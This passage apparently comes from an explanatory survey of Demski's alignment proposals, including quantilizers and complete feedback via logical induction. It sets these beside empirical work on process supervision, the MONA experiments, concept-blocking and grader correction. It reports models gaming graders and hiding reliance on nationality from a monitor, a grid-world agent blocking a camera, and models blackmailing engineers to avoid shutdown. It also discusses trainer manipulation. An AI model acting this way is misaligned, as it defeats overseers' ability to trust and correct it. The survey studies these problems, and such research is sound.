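The difference matters for what Christiano called inaccessible information, which a model may have and use even though nobody can train it to report it. For example, a language model might represent what a writer was really thinking. HCH is supposed to use only reasoning that people can follow, so an unsafe system that used inhuman concepts could outperform it. Demski's systems would train on large amounts of data. They could use such concepts if their standards of safe reasoning, which began with people, came to allow them.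 He argued that if the standards never did, no human-approved reasoning could allow them, and no robustly aligned method would do better. Shah found this a more achievable aim than learning at all levels. But the argument assumes that the standards survive many rounds of selection, and Demski himself had doubts about that.

The practical version also weakens robust listening, because people cannot give all their feedback in advance. If developers amplify a system that has very little human knowledge, they will probably get nonsense. If it has a moderate amount, they also risk getting a capable but malign system. They would have to alternate between adding feedback and amplifying, but a partly amplified system might already be sure that people are wrong about something important and stop listening to them on that subject. Demski found it hard to say how far developers could amplify before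 new feedback stopped working.

### Shah's dilemma

Shah thought that any system meant to learn at all levels faced a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock the system into misinterpreting all later feedback, or perhaps even ignoring it. If the order does not matter, the system cannot improve its interpretation over time, at least not consistently.

Demski replied by proposing to restart training from scratch whenever people add feedback. All feedback goes into one pool. The first round of training uses a literal interpretation of the whole pool to produce a distribution of systems. Those systems reinterpret the same pool with slightly more understanding to produce the next distribution, and so on. If the process converges, the result is as if training had used the best interpretation from the beginning. Demski admitted that constant restarts would be impractical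 and offered them only as proof that the trade-off can be avoided.

Shah still thought that the first few pieces of feedback would determine the first distribution, which might then lock in a bad interpretation. Demski agreed that this was true of the system in the post, but said that after a restart, all the feedback so far determines the first distribution. Shah replied that there must be some deeper misunderstanding. He thought they might need pseudocode to find it, and doubted that finding it would teach them anything new. They did not resolve the disagreement.

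Demski's reply seems to answer the dilemma about order, since shuffling the pool would change nothing and interpretation improves from round to round instead of from one piece of feedback to the next. But it does not completely remove lock-in. If a literal reading of the whole pool favours systems that misread people, every later round starts from those systems. To fix this, people must notice the problem and add enough feedback to change the first round.

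### Why Demski came to doubt quantilizers

Demski already suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point when he published the December model. If a random draw from the safe distribution has a probability *c* of catastrophe, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *q* has a risk of at most *c*/*q*. The risk is this high when all the catastrophic options score highly enough to be in the top fraction.

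This bound gets weaker with each repetition. Suppose *c* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1. The first round has a risk of at most 0.01. If the next round uses the result as its safe distribution, the bound rises to 0.1, and one more round raises it to 1, which is no limit at all. The real risk could be much lower, but the theory no longer gives any reason to think so. One commenter compared this to evolution, where a single generation can change only a limited amount but many generations can end up almost anywhere.

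Demski thought the total risk might stay limited if each round made the systems much better at detecting catastrophes, since each round could then add much less risk than the last. For example, if the first round added a risk of 0.01 and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.02. But he could not show that the systems would improve that quickly.

Value drift is a related problem. Quantilization relies on random choices being usually harmless, if mediocre. In a recursive system, a random choice may pick a poor value function, which selects a bad system. That system supplies a value function or safe distribution to another round, and nothing automatically corrects the error. Suppose 1% of systems are bad and one bad input always produces a bad output. With two inputs per step, 2% are bad after one round, about 47% after six and about 72% after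 seven. Good enough value functions could correct errors as they arise, but the designers of the first safe distribution would have to make it very likely that the process starts with such functions.

Demski also argued that the bound could fail in a single round. Suppose only one candidate system in a million fits the feedback well and shares people's values, so that *q* has to be about one in a million. There may also be ten catastrophic value systems, each just as coherent and just as common among the candidates. Then *c* is at least ten in a million, and the bound *c*/*q* is at least 10, which is too large to limit the risk.

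Demski had other complaints about quantilizers as models of thought. Each round builds a new account of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, with no guarantee that successive accounts are consistent. A quantilizer also returns a single result, which makes it a poor model of a group of experts with different specialities, and it treats beliefs about the world as secondary.

The comments under the post include two proposed repairs. One is to start from a good system and sample only small changes to it. The quantilizer would no longer have to find a good system among random ones, and designers would need to assume only that catastrophic changes are rare near an aligned system. They would also need a measure of distance that treats reversing the value function as a large change. Comparing systems' answers would be safer than comparing their internal weights, but it makes nearby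 systems harder to sample. Even a system with almost identical answers might propose a successor with reversed values, so the measure might also have to compare the answers of successors, and of their successors.

The other repair is to require every round to improve on the last, perhaps in several respects at once, and to stop when the system cannot do that safely. A round might have to halve the estimated chance of catastrophe. This requirement makes drift less likely but can end the process early. It also limits *q* to the share of samples that beat the current system. If only 5% do, *q* can be at most 0.05, and with *c* = 0.001 the bound for that round is no better than 0.02. As the system improves and fewer samples beat it, the bound gets worse unless *c* also falls.

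Earlier systems in the chain estimate the risks, so a single bad estimate could be catastrophic. Both repairs therefore need a first system that is already aligned and good at judging danger. Demski conceded to Shah that such schemes, including his own and Christiano's, might need so much competence to get started that anyone who could supply it would already know how to align a superhuman system.

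## Complete feedback and the training of current models on their reasoning

In 2024 Demski returned to whole-process feedback, now calling it "complete feedback" and basing it on logical induction instead of quantilizers. *Complete Feedback* is a short post that began as a private message, and Demski placed it in the same sequence as the 2020 agenda. When a commenter asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed that the idea deserved a better write-up.

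### A market that the trainer can enter

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements and refines them over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a version in which the statements include mathematical conjectures, the outputs of long computations and the algorithm's own probabilities. It works like a prediction market in which programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if the statement proves true, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. Traders that predict well grow richer and have more influence on prices.

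Traders have the same role as hypotheses in Bayesian learning. Demski calls feedback complete if the trainer can insert any trader into the market, and partial if it covers only some statements and leaves the system to work out the rest. An inserted trader can oppose another by computing all its trades and making the opposite ones. Suppose trader M buys ten shares at 60 cents in "the trainer will approve this plan". An opponent sells ten at the same price, the orders cancel, and M no longer moves the price. But if the trainer does approve the plan, M gains $4 and the opponent loses $4. A trader that predicts accurately but has bad aims could therefore bankrupt its opponent unless the trainer kept giving the opponent money. Demski also mentions letting trainers adjust a trader's weight directly, which would avoid that cost.

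In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies only reward, which cannot count against the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good. With complete feedback, the trainer can object to that hypothesis directly. Demski saw a similar problem in systems that learn only from whether statements are true. This training selects for hypotheses that predict well, but such a hypothesis can also use its predictions to influence the world.

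Demski therefore called complete feedback necessary for safety, in the sense that any narrower channel leaves some malign hypotheses that no feedback through it can rule out. He did not think it sufficient, because a malign trader with enough initial wealth could push the system into manipulating the trainer, who would then reinforce the trades that caused the manipulation. People still need to see inside the system so that someone can notice such traders and oppose them. However, complete feedback might not be necessary if a designer could exclude the malign hypotheses in advance by choosing a restricted class of models.

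### Which feedback to trust

A system that defers to all feedback may do so too early. If it predicts that the trainer will soon tell it to stay still, it stays still immediately. Demski answered that the trainer can plan a more careful instruction, such as "stay still from now until told otherwise." The system accepts all feedback it has already received, but it may distrust feedback it only expects.

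Demski calls feedback "legitimate" if the system has not obtained it by manipulating people, and wants trainers to teach the system this distinction. Suppose an assistant could win approval for a plan by explaining it or by frightening the user. Frightening the user may look worthwhile if the assistant would trust the approval either way, but not if it would disregard approval won through fear.

The same distrust could make the system harder to correct. A system that expects illegitimate feedback might modify itself to ignore that feedback, and if it has misjudged what is legitimate, its trainers can no longer correct the mistake. Demski left open whether one design could remove both the incentive to self-modify in this way and the incentive to manipulate.

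His 2025 post *Judgements* extends the idea by treating feedback as another kind of trading. In classical Bayesian learning, an observation sets a statement's probability to 100% and predictions must adjust. In a market, a judge who settles a bet behaves like a trader with unlimited money who will buy every share for $1. A less certain judge could push the price only part of the way to $1, or have a limited budget. Demski uses "judgement" for anything that can be both prediction and evidence. A trainer's complaint could then count against earlier prices while other traders bet that the complaint was mistaken.

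Demski argued that a trader can safely have unlimited money if it moves prices only to $0 or $1 and never changes its mind, because other traders cannot exploit it. Human trainers do change their minds, so if they had unlimited money, a trader that anticipated their reversals could keep profiting from them. They would therefore need limited budgets, which an accurate opponent can exhaust.

### Would the corrections last?

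Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on how the brain works, raised a related worry in the comments. Training continually changes a system to reduce some loss. If a trainer edits the system in a way that increases the loss, further training may produce a "repair" that works around the edit. Byrnes's example was giving an AI false beliefs about bioweapons while still training it to predict the world accurately.

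Byrnes had no such objection where more than one prediction would prove accurate. Whether someone expects to stand up or to stay seated, the expectation is correct if they then do it. Feedback that favours one of these expectations doesn't conflict with accuracy, and Byrnes would describe it as choosing the system's preferences. Demski agreed that a system may need a way to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. He also argued that beliefs are a type of decision, because they affect the world whenever someone acts on them.

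That covers part of what Demski wanted. He also wanted trainers to be able to oppose hypotheses that predict well but have harmful aims. Byrnes's worry still applies there, because the learning process keeps rewarding the accuracy that gives those hypotheses their influence. The logical induction criterion roughly requires that no efficient trader can keep exploiting the market. Demski expected a modified form of this criterion to provide guarantees for complete feedback, but he did not supply one.

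*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes learners that are themselves markets. In the simplest design, small programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and receives the next winner's bid. A program that pays 3, earns a reward of 1 and then sells the right for 4 gains 2. Programs can therefore profit from setting up good opportunities for others.

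Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh claim that such markets allow complete feedback, since anyone can change any aspect of the learner by adding a trader who profits if the change is beneficial. They call the claim informal and say that it needs formal results to make it precise. There is also a gap between their version and Demski's, because if traders get their income from reward, a trader that opposes the pursuit of reward needs another source. "Consumers" who bid for desirable states could replace the reward function and perhaps provide that income. Such markets are also hard to scale, because trying out programs blindly is much less efficient than backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and the market must store many more programs than it uses.

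### Rewarding the steps of an answer

Developers already give language models one kind of feedback on their reasoning, called process supervision. It rewards the intermediate steps, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer, whereas outcome supervision rewards the result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an influential experiment in which Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of solutions to maths problems and trained a verifier to predict their verdicts. Performance was about 8% better than with outcome supervision.

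A verifier of this kind can also supply rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 receive about −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69, so the doubtful step receives most of the penalty. Such a verifier would give a low reward to the pupil's step of cancelling the sixes in 16/64. But if the verifier scores plausible steps higher than valid ones, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

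Checking steps is expensive, and it may not be essential. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, given suitable data, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. A learner can then find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. With *n* recorded sequences of *H* steps, its error in estimating a policy's total reward is at most proportional to

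*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(*N*/δ)/*n*),

where *N* is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. *C* measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data include it. Halving the error bound takes four times as many sequences.

The advance is that *C* concerns single actions instead of whole sequences. Suppose the data contain ten independent yes-or-no choices made at random. If a policy always makes the same ten choices, its full sequence appears in about one of every 1,024 examples, but each choice appears in half of them, so *C* is only 2. This helps less with language models, because the situation usually includes all the text so far. The last step then identifies the whole sequence, so the ratio for that step is the same as the ratio for the sequence. Outcome and process supervision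 remain comparable, but both may need enormous amounts of data.

The equivalence can fail when a learner has to gather its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-step problem whose reward depends on *d* features. With outcome rewards alone, the number of trials needed grows exponentially in *d*, whereas with step rewards, roughly *d*²/ε² trials are enough to come within ε of the best policy.

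Both theorems concern how much data a learner needs to recover the true reward from records that reflect it faithfully, so neither addresses Demski's argument about the reward button. The button model would be just as accurate if each of the tidying robot's steps were rewarded through the same button.

### MONA

Shah, who had debated the 2020 criteria with Demski, is the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on how training should use step rewards. The paper observes that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn early actions that make later rewards easy to get. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), credits each action only with its immediate reward, which can include an overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness. If an action earns an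 immediate reward of 0.7 and leads to another 3 later, ordinary training without discounting credits it with 3.7, while MONA credits it with 0.7.

In one test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The graders checked whether the test cases were correct but not whether they were thorough. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led the model to write easy tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on hidden, high-quality tests. MONA models scored lower on their own tests but higher on the hidden ones. In another test, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

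Both methods used the same feedback, so the improvement came from cutting the link to later rewards. This is some evidence against Demski's view that people must correct hypotheses to prevent tampering, since here nobody even needed to detect the tampering. But MONA only removes an incentive to tamper. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, and the hypothesis that whatever the overseer approves is good still fits all the feedback. Approval must also be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcomes that a frozen model obtained after each action, reward hacking returned. Because of this independence, agents cannot learn good strategies that their overseers don't recognize as good.

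### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Process supervision grades written reasoning steps, which may not be what produces the answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) notes that developers cannot verify that a chain of thought was causally necessary for the answer. Penalising visible reasoning can also teach a model to hide its reasoning instead of changing it.

In the remaining MONA experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, and cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised references to nationality and found almost none after either ordinary or MONA training. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, so its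 decisions still depended on nationality even though the monitor had found almost no references to it. The MONA model's score barely changed. The penalty probably did not cause the concealment here, because the result was much the same in a run that accidentally rewarded references to nationality.

Feedback on a model's computation requires some way of reading it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use features of a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They compare pairs of responses to test which concepts distinguish the preferred response from the other. A person can then decide which of these concepts the model should not learn. One way to block a concept is to subtract its score from the reward. For example, a flattering response might have a reward of 2 and a flattery score of 1, while a plain response has a reward of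 1.5 and a flattery score of 0. Subtracting the full flattery score reduces the flattering response's reward to 1, so the plain response now has the higher reward.

To test four ways of blocking a concept, Bhalla and colleagues altered the training data for 5% of prompts to give Llama 3.1 8B unwanted traits such as overconfidence. All four substantially reduced the traits, although removing individual words or word fragments worked less reliably for diffuse traits. They also found that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, made a model easier to trick into breaking its safety rules.

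Of these methods, this one comes closest to inserting a trader against a hypothesis, since people can reject a lesson before the model learns it. That comparison, like the others here with Demski's criteria, is an inference from how the methods work. The resemblance is only partial because the scores, though they come from inside the network, measure properties of responses, such as flattery. The method could not detect an aim that made no difference to the responses in the data.

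### Generalising from corrections and correcting the grader

The best practical sign of learned generalisation comes from training models on the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic followed up earlier tests in which models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Anthropic found that training on good responses alone reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice about users' ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that closely resembled the test.

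These figures show that corrections spread well beyond the training examples, but not how far. They measure behaviour after training on written deliberation, so they also don't show whether the model decides for the reasons it gives.

Someone must also be able to correct the grader. In *Judgements*, Demski noted that reinforcement learning is better suited to mathematics, where developers can check answers, than to questions where the feedback is no more reliable than the reasoning it judges. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) work on writing stories and planning alignment experiments, which are both hard to check. A weaker model grades the work during training, and a stronger model, standing in for a human expert, periodically comments on samples. Ye and Benton then retrain the grader on those comments.

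They measured how much of the improvement from direct training on the expert's scores each grader recovered. For story writing with Qwen3-8B, an uncorrected grader recovered 8%. Graders retrained on comments recovered about 80% with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and 100% with three times fewer. For the research plans with Claude Haiku 4.5, recovery rose from 39% to 100% with ten times fewer samples. The written explanations mattered, since graders trained only on the expert's scores were much less robust.

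This makes the grader correctable, but the fixed standard moves up one level, from the grader to the expert's verdict. The feedback is also about finished stories and plans, not the reasoning that produced them. Some versions reuse old comments, but the system does not reconsider what the expert meant by them. Bhalla and colleagues' method comes closer to doing so, because a person can review old preferences and decide that people chose certain responses for their accuracy rather than their flattery. However, Demski wanted the system to learn this reinterpretation, and here a person does it.
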